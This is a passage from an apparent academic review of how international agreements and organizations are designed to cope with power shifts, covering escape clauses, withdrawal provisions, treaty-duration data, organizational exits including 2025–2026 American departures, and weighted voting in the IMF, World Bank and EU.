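In Koremenos's model, states use what they learn to write better terms. If they can't renegotiate, what they learn can lead to the end of the agreement. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models an agreement that favors one of two members, though neither knows which. The favored member receives a reward h, which could be a favorable ruling on an ambiguous rule, at random moments, on average λ times a year. The other receives nothing. Outside the agreement each would get s a year, and either can leave at any time, which ends it for both.

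Let p be the two members' shared estimate of the chance that the agreement favors member 1. In the simplest version, member 1 takes part only if pλh ≥ s, and member 2 only if (1−p)λh ≥ s. With λ = 1, h = 2 and s = 0.5, both take part only if p is between 0.25 and 0.75. If p is 0.8, member 2 refuses to sign, even though the agreement would produce a total of 2 a year and their outside options together only 1.

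If they do sign, the first reward shows which member the agreement favors, and the other one leaves. An agreement worth having is thus certain to end, after one year on average in this example. Slower rulings would make it last longer. The members prefer quick rulings because they get the rewards sooner, but a trade agreement also benefits consumers and others who aren't party to the disputes. If these outsiders' interests count for enough, the best rate is the slowest one at which both members would still sign. When each member is equally likely to be the favored one, that rate is 0.5 rulings a year, and the agreement lasts two years on average.

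A long period without rulings can also end the agreement if the two members would win rulings at different rates. Suppose that member 1 would win 1.2 rulings a year if the agreement favored it, and member 2 would win 0.8. Each year without a ruling makes it less likely that member 1 is the favored one. Starting from even odds, member 1 gives up after about 3.3 years. In an earlier version of the model, Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2023) assumed that a reward was good evidence, but not proof, of which member the agreement favored, and found that agreements could last too long as well as end too soon. Vague rules made them last longer, and precedents could shorten them by making future rulings too predictable.

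Bowen and colleagues see this pattern in the WTO's Appellate Body, which opened in 1995 as the final court for trade disputes. WTO rules were vague about when a country could use trade remedies such as anti-dumping duties. An early ruling against the United States set a precedent, and the United States learned that it would probably keep losing such cases. The United States had done more than any other state to build the trade regime, but it disabled the court in 2019.

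The model leaves out the possibility that the favored member pays the other to stay. In the example, the favored member gets 2 a year once the matter is settled, so it could pay the other 0.5 a year and still have 1.5, three times its outside option. The other member wouldn't need to trust a long-term promise, because it could leave as soon as the payments stopped. A review date of the kind Koremenos describes would give them an occasion to agree on the payments. The case for keeping rules vague is therefore strongest where members have no practical way to compensate each other.

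The government that takes part in the review may not be the one that signed the agreement. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018), in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, model talks in which voters may replace one of the governments and any deal made before the election becomes the starting point for later renegotiation. They find that the threat of replacement makes the talks more likely to succeed under some conditions and causes them to fail under others, and that it changes how the states divide the gains. For example, a foreign government might offer more now to bind a hostile successor, or offer less because it hopes for a friendlier one. Their examples of deals that a successor might not honor include the Paris climate agreement and the nuclear deal with Iran.

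### Whom to admit, and when

Members can also change the regime by admitting other states. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) examined how states supply multilateral cooperation through admission standards and the order and speed in which candidates enter, rather than the well-studied question of why states want it. They argued that a regime can reach deeper cooperation if the states keenest to cooperate start it and admit the others in sequence.

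The order in which states join can affect how much an agreement requires. Suppose five states want to cut some harmful activity by 80, 70, 40, 30 and 20 percent. If all five write the agreement together and decide by simple majority, they will settle on 40, the middle preference. The two keenest states could instead start alone at 70 percent and require four fifths of the votes for any later change. The others might still join if they preferred 70 percent to staying outside, but their three votes out of five would not be enough to lower the target. Under simple majority rule, they could lower it to 40 once all three had joined. Starting with the keenest states therefore works only with a voting rule that protects early members, and the same rule could later keep a rising member from changing terms that no longer suit it.

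Entry conditions can separate cooperative candidates from uncooperative ones, much as a penalty for using an escape clause separates the years when a state badly needs to escape from the years when it doesn't. If membership is worth 20 to a state, and the required reforms impose a burden of 8 on a cooperative state and 25 on an uncooperative one, only the cooperative state will apply. Kydd (2001), in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, used this logic to explain how NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which had to meet standards on democracy, civilian control of the military and disputes with their neighbors. Kydd also argued that enlargement built trust between NATO and its new members but damaged trust with Russia, which stayed outside and could see a larger alliance as a threat.

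Both ideas have problems if the reluctant state is also the rising one. Suppose its outside option improves, so that membership is worth 20 to it now but 2 less each year. It will accept reforms that lower its payoff by 8 only for the next six years. If the founders admit it last because it is the least keen, it may no longer want to join by then. Even if it joins, its reforms show only what it wants at entry, not what it will demand once it is stronger, so the commitment problem remains.

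### A decline that everyone can see coming

These models mostly deal with surprises. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, new pressures arise every year, and in the learning models, members discover an unknown but unchanging fact about the agreement. A founder's decline in power, however, may be permanent, and all the members may expect it when they sign.

This matters most for escape clauses. The founder in the earlier example faces a temptation of 4 in ordinary years and values staying in at 25. Suppose that, as it declines, the ordinary temptation grows by 1 a year and the value of staying in, including everything it expects to follow, falls by 2 a year. After t years, the price of using the clause must be above 4 + t and below 25 − 2t. A price of 12 becomes too high after six and a half years, and from then on the founder will cheat in the next crisis instead of paying. The members could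 adjust the price, but the two limits meet at 11 after seven years, and after that no price works. Until then, a well-chosen price can still get the regime through temporary crises.

Rosendorff and Milner's claim that escape clauses ease the first negotiation is also weaker here, because it rests partly on the idea that states bargain less fiercely when they can't tell who will gain or lose later. A founder that expects trouble does know, and it would presumably press for a light penalty for using the clause, while the rising member pressed for a heavy one. Vague rules won't help much either, because the members already have a good idea of who will do better under them. In Bowen and colleagues' model, strong beliefs about this prevent an agreement from starting. Compensation could still make an agreement worthwhile for both members.

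Limited duration fares better, though for a different reason from the one in Koremenos's models. Members have less to learn about a decline they can foresee, and the insurance argument assumes that renegotiation restores a member to its proper position, whereas a declining founder risks losing from it. But the drift calculation does not depend on uncertainty, and foresight makes the problem easier. If members expect a drift of 2 points a year, they can write a schedule that moves the shares by that much each year without new talks. If the true drift is 3 points, the gap grows by only 1 point a year and takes ten years to reach 10 points, compared with a little over three years without the schedule.

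A schedule still has to give the founder enough to make signing worthwhile, but not so much that the rising member later leaves. In the first two-period example, the founder's share of the second prize must be between 0.36 and 0.405.

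## Statistical studies of treaty texts and withdrawals

A formal model can show that a treaty term would make sense, but not whether states choose it for that reason or whether it works once they have signed. To find out, researchers have coded the texts of hundreds of agreements and compiled records of which members left.

### Uncertainty and limited duration

Koremenos built one such data set, the Continent of International Law (COIL), partly to test her prediction that states limit an agreement's duration when they are unsure how it will turn out. She randomly sampled 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the UN's treaty series. They date from 1925 to 2004, and more than two thirds are from 1970 to 1999. One team of coders judged what problem the states faced and a separate team recorded the agreements' terms, so the first team could not infer uncertainty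 from an expiry date.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, reports that 60 percent of the agreements faced high uncertainty. To classify an agreement this way, coders had to argue either that shocks could greatly change who gained from it or that nobody could tell how it would work in practice. More than half of all the agreements had a limited term, and she finds strong support for a link between high uncertainty and limited terms. About 140 agreements had high uncertainty and 94 had low uncertainty. With groups of that size, the shares with a limited term would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so a weak link might go undetected.

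The same pattern appears among the 76 sampled agreements that included the United States. Executive agreements, which American presidents conclude without sending them to the Senate as treaties, faced high uncertainty far more often than treaties did, and far more of them had a limited term.

These codes record what scholars later thought about a field, not what negotiators believed at the time. They also put surprises and foreseeable trends in the same category. For example, the coders counted coffee quotas as highly uncertain, although African exporters could already see their own production growing when they negotiated the quotas. COIL therefore supports the claim that states limit the duration of agreements when conditions are likely to change, but it can't show whether they do so because they expect a power shift.

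### Withdrawal clauses and notice periods

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied how states write withdrawal clauses, including how long a member must wait after giving notice. The clauses vary a great deal, and Koremenos and Nau trace the variation to the kind of problem the states are trying to solve. A member can leave the IMF at any time. The Paris climate agreement barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice. A state that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, must go on protecting existing investments for 20 years.

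*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons why withdrawal clauses might attract members. A state can join knowing that it may leave if others do or if conditions change, and a long notice period protects it against a partner's sudden exit.

A notice period removes the gain from leaving by surprise. In the earlier repeated game, a member receives 3 a year for complying, 5 for cheating and 1 after a collapse. If it could leave overnight and the others took a year to react, it would receive the 5 before falling to 1. If it must give a year's notice and comply in the meantime, the others can prepare, and it goes straight from 3 to 1. But if a power shift has raised its outside option from 1 to 4, it will still leave, only a year later.

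The waiting period before a withdrawal can still be useful if the members spend it bargaining. Most international organizations require a wait of six months to a year, according to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026). In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. The United States won lower costs and canceled its departure before the waiting period ended.

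### Vetoes and exit rights as insurance for weak members

Koremenos and her colleagues attribute flexible terms mainly to uncertainty, while Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans (2024), in *Insuring the Weak*, attribute them to power. A weak state that joins an organization risks losing later votes, so before it signs it wants either a veto or a right to leave.

A few invented numbers illustrate their model. Weak members gain 10 from an organization's original policies. Once it exists, the strong members can pass new policies that transfer value from the weak members to themselves. If the weak members have no veto and no right to leave, breaking away would damage their reputations and disrupt their affairs, a loss of 4. They would therefore put up with losing as much as 14 to the new policies, and could end up 4 worse off than if they had never joined. They can foresee this, so they stay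 out. A free right to leave caps their loss at 10, and a veto prevents any loss. The strong members prefer to grant the exit right, because it gets the weak members to join and still lets the strong members take up to 10 from them.

If weak members could gain more by leaving while the others remained bound than by staying, they would immediately use a free exit right. The strong members would then do better to offer a veto instead, unless leaving without permission was also profitable.

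An earlier draft by Daßler and colleagues gives the counts for 264 organizations, nearly all founded between 1945 and 2014:

| Voting rule at the founding | Organizations | With a withdrawal clause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 | 41% |
| Majority, one vote per member | 122 | 70 | 57% |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 | 77% |

The gap remained when they controlled for issue area, membership size, enforcement powers and differences among the founders. The predicted chance of a withdrawal clause was then about 70 percent without unanimity and 40 percent with it. Unequal founders were also more likely to include one. The predicted chance ranged from below 20 percent where founders were close to equal and decided unanimously to above 90 percent where they were most unequal and had no unanimity rule.

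This supports their theory better than a simple link between exit clauses and uncertainty would. If states wanted these clauses only because a shock might hit one of them and not the others, every member would want one regardless of the voting rule.

Daßler and colleagues don't claim that voting rules cause exit clauses, since founders settle both at the same time. Missing data reduced the full analysis to 171 organizations. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the organizations that decide by unanimity and have no exit clause include loose bodies such as the Arctic Council, whose members have few binding duties to escape.

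In a later essay, *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, the three argue that declining powers now use these safeguards for their own benefit. As Western founders lose vote shares, majorities and influence over staff, they use vetoes and exit threats to extract concessions or to obstruct. The essay proposes special privileges for both declining and rising powers, and penalties for powerful members that leave. The design data describe organizations only at their founding, so testing this argument requires records of which members left.

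### Why raw survival rates mislead

Whether agreements with a particular term last longer may be a poor test of that term, because some agreements are meant to expire. Julian Nyarko made a similar comparison between American treaties and executive agreements, using the official list of those in force. Treaties stayed on the list longer, and he concluded that they were the stronger form of commitment. Koremenos objected that he had counted every planned expiry as a failure.

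Her examples include four agreements between 1957 and 1967 under which the United States sold surplus farm goods to Taiwan. Each was temporary, and the two governments changed the goods and quantities every few years. By Nyarko's measure these agreements ended repeatedly, but the cooperation lasted a decade and its terms kept up with changing conditions. A better measure would follow the cooperation from one agreement to the next.

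That solves the counting problem but leaves a deeper one, known as selection. States choose flexible terms where they expect trouble, so flexible agreements face harder conditions from the start. Imagine 200 agreements, half in calm fields and half in turbulent ones, and suppose that flexible terms help in both:

| | Rigid agreements | Still alive after 20 years | Flexible agreements | Still alive after 20 years |
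|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm fields | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Turbulent fields | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| Together | 100 | 80 (80%) | 100 | 67 (67%) |

Flexible terms raise survival by 5 percentage points in calm fields and 20 in turbulent ones, but flexible agreements survive less often overall. A researcher who ignored the difference between fields would wrongly conclude that flexible terms reduce survival.

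Comparing agreements within the same kind of field removes the error only if the researcher can tell the fields apart. Suppose coders put a quarter of the agreements in the wrong field, regardless of their terms. Among agreements coded as belonging to calm fields, 86 percent of the rigid ones and 75 percent of the flexible ones would survive. Among those coded as belonging to turbulent fields, the figures would be 69 and 63 percent. Flexibility would still look harmful in both groups, so the quality of COIL's uncertainty codes matters a great deal.

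The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Governments that badly want an agreement to last may draft its review dates and exit terms more carefully, but the agreement might have lasted anyway.

### Does flexibility deepen cooperation or prolong it?

Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, studied this question in trade. WTO rules let members impose anti-dumping duties, but a government can use this escape only if it has a domestic anti-dumping law. Kucik and Reinhardt found that governments with such a law were more likely to join the WTO, promised tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice.

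This supports the prediction that states commit more deeply when they have a way out. It is more informative than a survival rate because it compares how much governments promised as well as whether they joined. But selection is a problem here too, because a government that already plans to open its markets has good reason to pass an anti-dumping law first. Correcting for this statistically requires a variable that affects whether a government passes the law but not how much it wants free trade, and such variables are hard to find. The result also concerns temporary protection for particular industries, so it doesn't show whether access to such protection would keep a founding member in a regime after a lasting loss of power.

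Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, argued that states designing a treaty also take account of the agreements they already have with each other. Earlier agreements give them a record of how a partner behaves, so they need less flexibility in a new one. If so, a treaty with few flexible terms may reflect confidence between its members, and researchers who study treaties one at a time will misread it as rigid. However, states that trust each other sign more agreements in the first place, so trust itself may explain the lack of flexible terms. The record is also less useful when power shifts, since a partner that kept its promises while it was weak may behave differently once it is strong.

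Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, collected data on bilateral investment treaties, which let a foreign investor take a government to arbitration. They argued that governments renegotiate after learning what their promises mean in law and in politics, and that they learn most when an investor brings a case. The data supported this argument. In Bowen and colleagues' model, a ruling that shows which member an agreement favors can end the agreement, but Haftel and Thompson's evidence suggests that a ruling can also lead to better terms.

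However, the result may not carry over to a large regime, because two governments can reopen a treaty far more easily than a hundred can. It also cannot fully separate the effect of learning from that of pressure, because a government that faces an expensive claim learns something about its treaty and also comes under pressure from voters and ministries that want the treaty changed.

Studies of organizations usually measure whether they survive. Debre and Dijkstra (2021) found that those with large secretariats were less likely to die. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, attribute this to such organizations coping better with outside pressure. A capable staff can look for compromises and keep the work going when members quarrel. But states also give large staffs to the organizations they value most,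 and they would probably try hardest to save those anyway. Enlarging the staff of an organization that its members no longer want might therefore do little to help it survive.

### Which members withdraw

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news archives, supplemented by the organizations' own records, for exits from 534 organizations between 1914 and 2022. They included only organizations with at least three member states, a founding treaty and a secretariat, which leaves out most arms treaties and the Paris agreement. They found 488 exits, of which 387 were voluntary withdrawals and the rest suspensions. Withdrawals averaged between three and four a year, and the rate hasn't risen in recent years, even though there are now many more organizations to leave. Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization* reports that the withdrawals involved 127 countries but only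 90 of the organizations.

In their first study, from 2019, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas examined about 200 withdrawals since 1945. The main predictors of withdrawal were how far a government's preferences were from those of the other members and whether other states had already left. Democracy, in the country and in the organization, also mattered. Nationalism didn't, although it gets attention in accounts of Brexit and the Trump administrations. Researchers disagree about whether states are more likely to leave organizations with greater authority. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found in 2021 that they are, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no such link, and neither did Dijkstra and Ghassim in 2024.

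The later work also finds that countries whose relative power is declining are more likely to withdraw. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain this as bargaining. A declining member expects to have less influence later, so it makes its most drastic threat now, while a rising member can wait. The declining state in Fearon's model reasons the same way, but about going to war rather than withdrawing.

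If withdrawal is a bargaining move, most threats should end in a settlement and many departures should be temporary. By some calculations, governments carry out about one withdrawal threat in ten. About half of the states that leave come back, although the 2024 article puts the figure at 40 percent. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in 1983 and returned in 2003. It left again in 2018 and returned in 2023, partly because it didn't want China to shape global standards in its absence.

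These figures partly support the claim that declining powers use exit rights as leverage, since decline does predict withdrawal. Daßler and colleagues also say that major powers increasingly use vetoes and exit clauses, but the number of withdrawals has stayed steady. The increase may be in threats, which are much harder to count because nobody keeps a complete record of private talks between governments. Decline is also hard to separate from disagreement, because a government whose preferences have moved away from everyone else's will lose more votes even if its economy and army are as strong as ever.

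### What happens to the organization

An international organization can usually survive a member's withdrawal. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. They counted an organization as dead when it had fewer than three members, held no full meeting for ten years or dissolved its secretariat. They estimated how a withdrawal changed the risk of death in the following year, controlling for region, mandate, scope, membership and the world wars.

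Withdrawals in general had no statistically significant effect on an organization's survival, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one. It is a 58 percent increase in the risk of death, with a margin of error from a fall of about 60 percent to a sixfold rise. Withdrawal by a founding member raised the risk about fivefold, with a range from 1.4 to almost 20 times. When an economically powerful member left, the organization appeared more likely to survive.

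The last two results rest on very few deaths. About 0.7 percent of organizations die in an average year. At that rate, about half a death would be expected in the year after the 74 withdrawals by founding members in the data, and a fivefold risk implies two or three. The estimate for powerful members is so extreme that it almost certainly means no organization died in the year after one left. But there were only 100 such withdrawals, and at the normal death rate the chance of no deaths after them is about 50 percent. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also ran longer-term tests, with mostly similar results, and describe cases in which a powerful member's exit led to reforms or to its return. The cases make their explanation plausible, but the statistics alone are weak evidence that losing a powerful member helps an organization survive.

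The article counts every state that joined at the start as a founding member, however small. It counts a member as powerful if it is in the top fifth of the membership by economic output, or among the three largest economies, whether or not it helped write the rules. Neither category therefore singles out a regime's founder. The article gives no separate estimate for states that belong to both groups, which are the important case.

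Survival is also a poor measure of how much an organization still does. An organization may lose its largest contributor and hold meetings for decades with a smaller budget and fewer tasks. Other members may follow a powerful state out. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more states had left by 2017, though the organization survived. Such chains are uncommon, and some of the eight may have left because they shared Britain's complaints rather than following its example.

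### American departures in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the United States has tested these patterns on a larger scale. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) describes an executive order from February of that year that called for a review of every intergovernmental organization the country belonged to. The country has since left the World Health Organization, and its third departure from UNESCO takes effect on 31 December 2026. On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum announcing withdrawal from 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN.

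By Good Authority's count, only six of the 66 bodies in the official total meet the usual definition of a formal organization. They include the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the others are forums, funds, coalitions or programs. A few, such as the United Nations University, have no member states, so a country has no membership to give up.

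Six withdrawals would still be a break with the past, because the United States had left 18 formal organizations in its history and never more than two in a year. But it belongs to about 90, so six is roughly 7 percent of its memberships. Some of these withdrawals may never take effect, since most organizations have a waiting period during which a government can change its mind.

The United States is staying in NATO, in the UN, where it has a Security Council veto, and in the World Bank, where it holds the largest share of the votes. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that the announced departures are mostly from smaller bodies in which it has less influence and whose work the administration dislikes. This pattern fits the idea that a founder is more likely to stay where the rules still protect it, but it fits equally well with the simpler idea that a government keeps the memberships it finds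 most useful. One country's choices under one administration can't show which explanation is right, because the organizations that give the United States the most control are also among those that matter most to it.

Counts of withdrawals also do not capture members that stay but do not cooperate. The United States has delayed or withheld its dues to the UN and some of its agencies, and it has blocked new judges for the WTO's Appellate Body without leaving the WTO. A founder that holds a veto or pays a large share of the budget can stop much of an organization's work while it remains a member. Because it has not left, its partners cannot fill its seat or adjust to its departure.

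## Comparisons of organizations with weighted votes

A founder that stays in an organization but stops cooperating can do much of its damage through its votes. If votes depend on something measurable, such as output or population, members can in principle reallocate them as the founder declines. Some organizations reallocate votes every year, and others only after long bargaining. The UN has never added a permanent member to the Security Council.

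### Three ways of updating votes

In the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states vote on most EU laws, voting weights update automatically. A proposal usually passes if 55 percent of the states support it (15 of the 27) and those states contain at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The population figures change every year, and no single government can veto the new ones. Before this rule took effect in 2014, governments set each state's number of votes by treaty. Germany, France, Italy and Britain had 29 each, although Germany had well over ten million more people than any of the others.

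An automatic formula also adjusts votes when membership changes. Britain had about 13 percent of the EU's population when it left in 2020, so the share of a remaining state with 10 percent rose to about 11.5 percent without negotiation. But the EU's formula uses only population, so it would not reflect a shift in wealth or military strength. Every member must ratify a treaty to change the formula.

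The IMF and the World Bank also have formulas, but their members treat them as a starting point for negotiation. An IMF member's quota sets how much it pays in and most of its votes. Under the formula introduced in 2008, a member's calculated quota is proportional to

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the member's share of the world total. Openness covers its trade and other current payments, variability is how much its foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are mainly its holdings of gold and foreign currency. The exponent narrows the gaps slightly, so a member whose weighted total is ten times another's has a calculated quota 8.9 times as large. All members also share about 5.5 percent of the votes equally.

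Even if the IMF applied this formula mechanically, votes would trail economic growth. Suppose a state has 10 percent of the world total on every variable, and its share of GDP doubles while its other shares stay the same. Its weighted total rises only from 10 to 15 percent.

The World Bank's formula for calculating members' shares, revised in 2015, is (0.8 × GDP + 0.2 × IDA)^0.95. IDA is a member's contributions to the International Development Association, the Bank's fund for the poorest countries, with recent contributions counting most. A declining founder can therefore keep some of its calculated share by giving more.

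Druschke and Nievas (2026), in *The Global Democratic Deficit*, compiled contributions, votes and spending for more than 60 international organizations from 1920 onward. They found that the IMF and the World Bank have seldom used their procedures for adjusting shares. The American share of IMF votes has fallen from 33 percent at the founding to 16.5 percent, closely following the American share of world GDP (adjusted for differences in prices). China's share has lagged behind its economic growth since the 1980s. A reform agreed in 2010 raised China's share from 3.7 percent to about 6.1 percent, but it took effect only in 2016.

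Any change in IMF quotas needs 85 percent of the total votes, and the members can't change a state's quota without its consent. So when a state's share falls, it is normally because other states' quotas have grown faster than its own.

No formula determines which countries hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council. *Renegotiating the World Order* (Lipscy 2017), which compares how international organizations respond to rising powers, identifies Japan and Germany as the obvious candidates for a seat. By one widely used index of national capability, Japan has outranked Britain and France since roughly the 1970s. In 2010 Japan and Germany together paid about 20 percent of the UN's regular budget, while China paid 3.2 percent and Russia 1.6 percent.

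Without a formula, giving one state a seat also invites others to ask why they didn't get one. In 1926 the League of Nations proposed a permanent Council seat for Germany, and Brazil and Spain demanded the same. The permanent members refused but offered "semi-permanent" seats that depended on election by the Assembly. Both announced they would leave, and although Spain changed its mind, Brazil never came back. A formula wouldn't have satisfied everyone, but it would have given the League a reason for treating Germany differently that didn't depend on the permanent members' opinion of Brazil.

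### How votes turn into power

A member's voting power can change abruptly even when its share of the votes barely changes. A common measure of voting power is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who wrote about weighted voting in 1965. A member is critical to a winning combination of members if the others in it would lose the vote without that member. A member's score is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the total of these counts for all members.

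Suppose A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 votes, and a proposal needs 51. The winning combinations are A with B, A with C, and all three together. A is critical in every one because B and C have only 50 votes together. B and C are each critical only when paired with A. A therefore accounts for three of the five cases in which a member is critical, which gives it 60 percent of the Banzhaf power.

If A loses 5 votes to B, then B and C can win with 55 votes. Any two members can then pass a proposal, so each member is critical in two winning coalitions and has a third of the power.

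| Votes of A, B and C | What can pass a proposal | Banzhaf power of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 51, 29, 20 | A alone | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 50, 30, 20 | A with either of the others | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 45, 35, 20 | Any two | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 35, 34, 31 | Any two | 33%, 33%, 33% |

A has complete control with 51 votes but loses it at 49, because B and C then have 51 between them. A's share of the power falls to one third, and losing 14 more votes doesn't reduce it further. This helps explain why a founder may resist a reform of one or two percentage points that looks trivial to everyone else. A rising member can also win a larger share of the votes without deciding any more outcomes than before.

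The Banzhaf measure treats all combinations of members as equally likely, which is rarely true of states. If B and C are rivals and never vote together, A is as dominant with 45 votes as it was with 50. Estimates of voting power are therefore a poor guide to who will win, and are most useful for finding where a change in votes could matter.

### How the IMF's 85 percent rule kept the American veto

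Members can also protect a founder by raising the voting threshold. The IMF's original articles required 80 percent of the votes to change quotas. A 1969 amendment raised this to 85 percent for changes that follow a general review, and a 1978 amendment extended that requirement to all quota changes.

In 1969 the United States still held more than a fifth of the votes, enough for a veto under the old rule, so it did not yet need the first amendment. The immediate gain went to the six members of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, which together had more than 15 percent and could now block a reform. The American share later fell below 20 percent, and under the old rule the other members could have outvoted the United States. With 16.5 percent it can still block a quota change alone. The World Bank raised its threshold for amending its articles from 80 to 85 percent in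 1989.

The American margin is small. If the other members' votes grew by 10 percent of today's total and the United States took no part, its share would fall to 15 percent (16.5 divided by 110). The others would then hold exactly the 85 percent they need. But the increase itself requires 85 percent of the vote, so they can't make it without American consent.

This resembles the founder's guaranteed later share in the two-period example. It may have helped Congress accept the decline in the American vote share, although the sequence of events doesn't prove this.

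The veto also covers matters other than quotas. *In the Shadow of Intervention* (Carnegie and Clark 2020) describes an amendment proposed in 1997 to give special drawing rights, a reserve asset that members can exchange for hard currency, to states that had joined the IMF since 1981. About a fifth of the membership, including Russia and Iran, had never received any. The amendment needed approval from three fifths of the members, together holding 85 percent of the votes. The United States held it up until Congress ratified it in 2009.

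### Why some organizations adjust faster

Lipscy's explanation rests on the alternatives open to dissatisfied members. Many kinds of donor can give development aid, including single governments, regional banks and private foundations, so a member unhappy with the World Bank can credibly threaten to take its money elsewhere. A rival to the IMF is much harder to build, because a lender in a financial crisis needs a great deal of money at short notice, access to sensitive information, and a membership wide enough to give it political cover when it imposes unpopular conditions. Lipscy concludes that organizations facing strong competition must adjust or lose members, while those without it can resist change for decades and remain important.

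Lipscy's central comparison is Japan's campaign for more influence in the 1980s. Stanford News' *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, an interview with him, notes that Japan ranked fifth in IMF votes in 1980 although it had the world's second-largest economy. Japan threatened to withhold contributions from both the IMF and the World Bank, and it got what it wanted much sooner from the Bank.

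This is a good comparison because the two organizations had nearly the same members, the same founder and similar voting systems, and faced similar demands from the same state. Lipscy also examines the League of Nations, the UN, the EU, the body that manages internet domain names, and Intelsat, a satellite organization that based votes on use.

Declining or outvoted founders can use outside options too. Before its first departure from UNESCO, the United States objected to paying the largest share of the budget while having the same single vote as every other member, and it asked in vain for rules requiring the support of the major contributors. It left, but serious reform came only in 1999. At the International Fund for Agricultural Development, however, a threat to withdraw American money led to more favorable voting rules.

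In *Power and Global Economic Institutions*, Kaya finds that Brazil, China and India turned their economic growth into votes more successfully at the IMF than at the World Bank in the reforms of 2008–2010. This seems to contradict Lipscy's result, because they should have done better at the Bank if competition were the whole explanation.

Kaya argues that institutions "adjust" economic power in several ways before it becomes voting power. How willing the leading states are to share control depends partly on what they think an organization is for, so the same founder can want different rules in different organizations. The United States and its allies, for example, gave the IMF and the World Bank weighted votes but planned equal votes for the International Trade Organization. Funding also matters. The World Bank's main lending arm raises money by selling bonds, while the IMF cannot borrow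 from markets in the same way and depends more on its members.

Existing procedures can also slow a redistribution. World Bank members have a pre-emptive right to buy additional shares when others would otherwise overtake them. A state that has 5 of 100 shares and doubles its holding raises its stake to about 9.5 percent if nobody else buys, but stays at 5 percent if every other member also doubles its holding. When China asked for a larger subscription in the 1980s, 21 members used this right to keep their relative positions. Prestige appears to matter as well as policy. Since 1990 Britain and France have asked for equal IMF quotas, so that neither ranks below the other.

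The two accounts differ partly because Lipscy measures how quickly and how often organizations adjust over decades, while Kaya measures how much rising states gained in one round of reform. That round took place during and after a financial crisis, when the IMF had particular reason to want money from countries with large reserves. A rising state that can withhold money the organization urgently needs has leverage even if it has no alternative organization to turn to. Lipscy's theory is probably better at predicting the usual pace of change, and Kaya's at explaining why a particular reform departs from it.

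Using their own data on World Bank reforms from 1944 to 2018, Carnegie and Clark found that American allies benefited more often than other states. Non-allies gained mainly when the Bank's work in their country was going badly and they might leave or stop cooperating as a result. Carnegie and Clark attribute part of this to staff who expect the United States to intervene if a reform displeases it, so Washington often doesn't have to ask.

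This is compatible with Lipscy's account, because he compares organizations while they compare members within one. It also suggests a limit to his Japanese example. Japan was an American ally, and a founder may give up votes more readily to an ally than to a rival growing at the same rate.

### Threats, promises and arguments

Zangl and colleagues (2016), in *Imperfect adaptation*, also treat bargaining leverage as central, arguing that an institution adjusts if a rising state can undermine it and credibly threaten to do so. They tested this on two changes that did not involve formal votes. In the WTO, a small group of developed economies known as the Quad had dominated negotiations. India and Brazil led a coalition of developing countries and won places in a new core group, while Japan lost its place. At the IMF, China won more even-handed surveillance, the Fund's regular scrutiny of members'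 economies. Surveillance had previously concentrated on developing countries and exchange rates.

The WTO case shows that rising states can gain influence while the voting rules stay the same. In the IMF case, it is difficult to say how much China's threat to disengage mattered, because the financial crisis had also convinced IMF staff that rich countries' banks could endanger everyone else. The staff were calling for broader surveillance themselves, and in some respects went further than China had asked.

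Four years later, Kruck and Zangl, in *The Adjustment of International Institutions to Global Power Shifts*, criticized this whole line of research, including the 2016 article that Zangl had co-written. In their view, it had wrongly assumed that states seeking change always rely on threats. They distinguish four strategies, and collected cases of each from other researchers:

| Strategy | How the challenger tries to get its way | A case with some success | A case that failed |
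|---|---|---|---|
| Power bargaining | Threatens to leave, obstruct or withdraw support | China and IMF surveillance | Japan's attempt to end the ban on commercial whaling |
| Strategic co-optation | Offers money, support or better compliance | China's observer status in the Arctic Council | Japan's bid for a permanent Security Council seat |
| Rhetorical coercion | Shames defenders of the old terms in front of others | The first Hague peace conference, 1899 | The second Hague conference, 1907 |
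| Principled persuasion | Convinces defenders that the change is right or useful | Japan's revision of its "unequal treaties" with Western powers | Japan's early appeals to the whaling commission |

Kruck and Zangl expect states that want modest changes to use promises or persuasion, and states that want to change an institution's basic principles to use threats or shaming. Shaming and persuasion also require some standing with the audience. Lipscy, who contributed to the same collection, thinks the choice depends more on relative power than on how far the two sides' aims differ.

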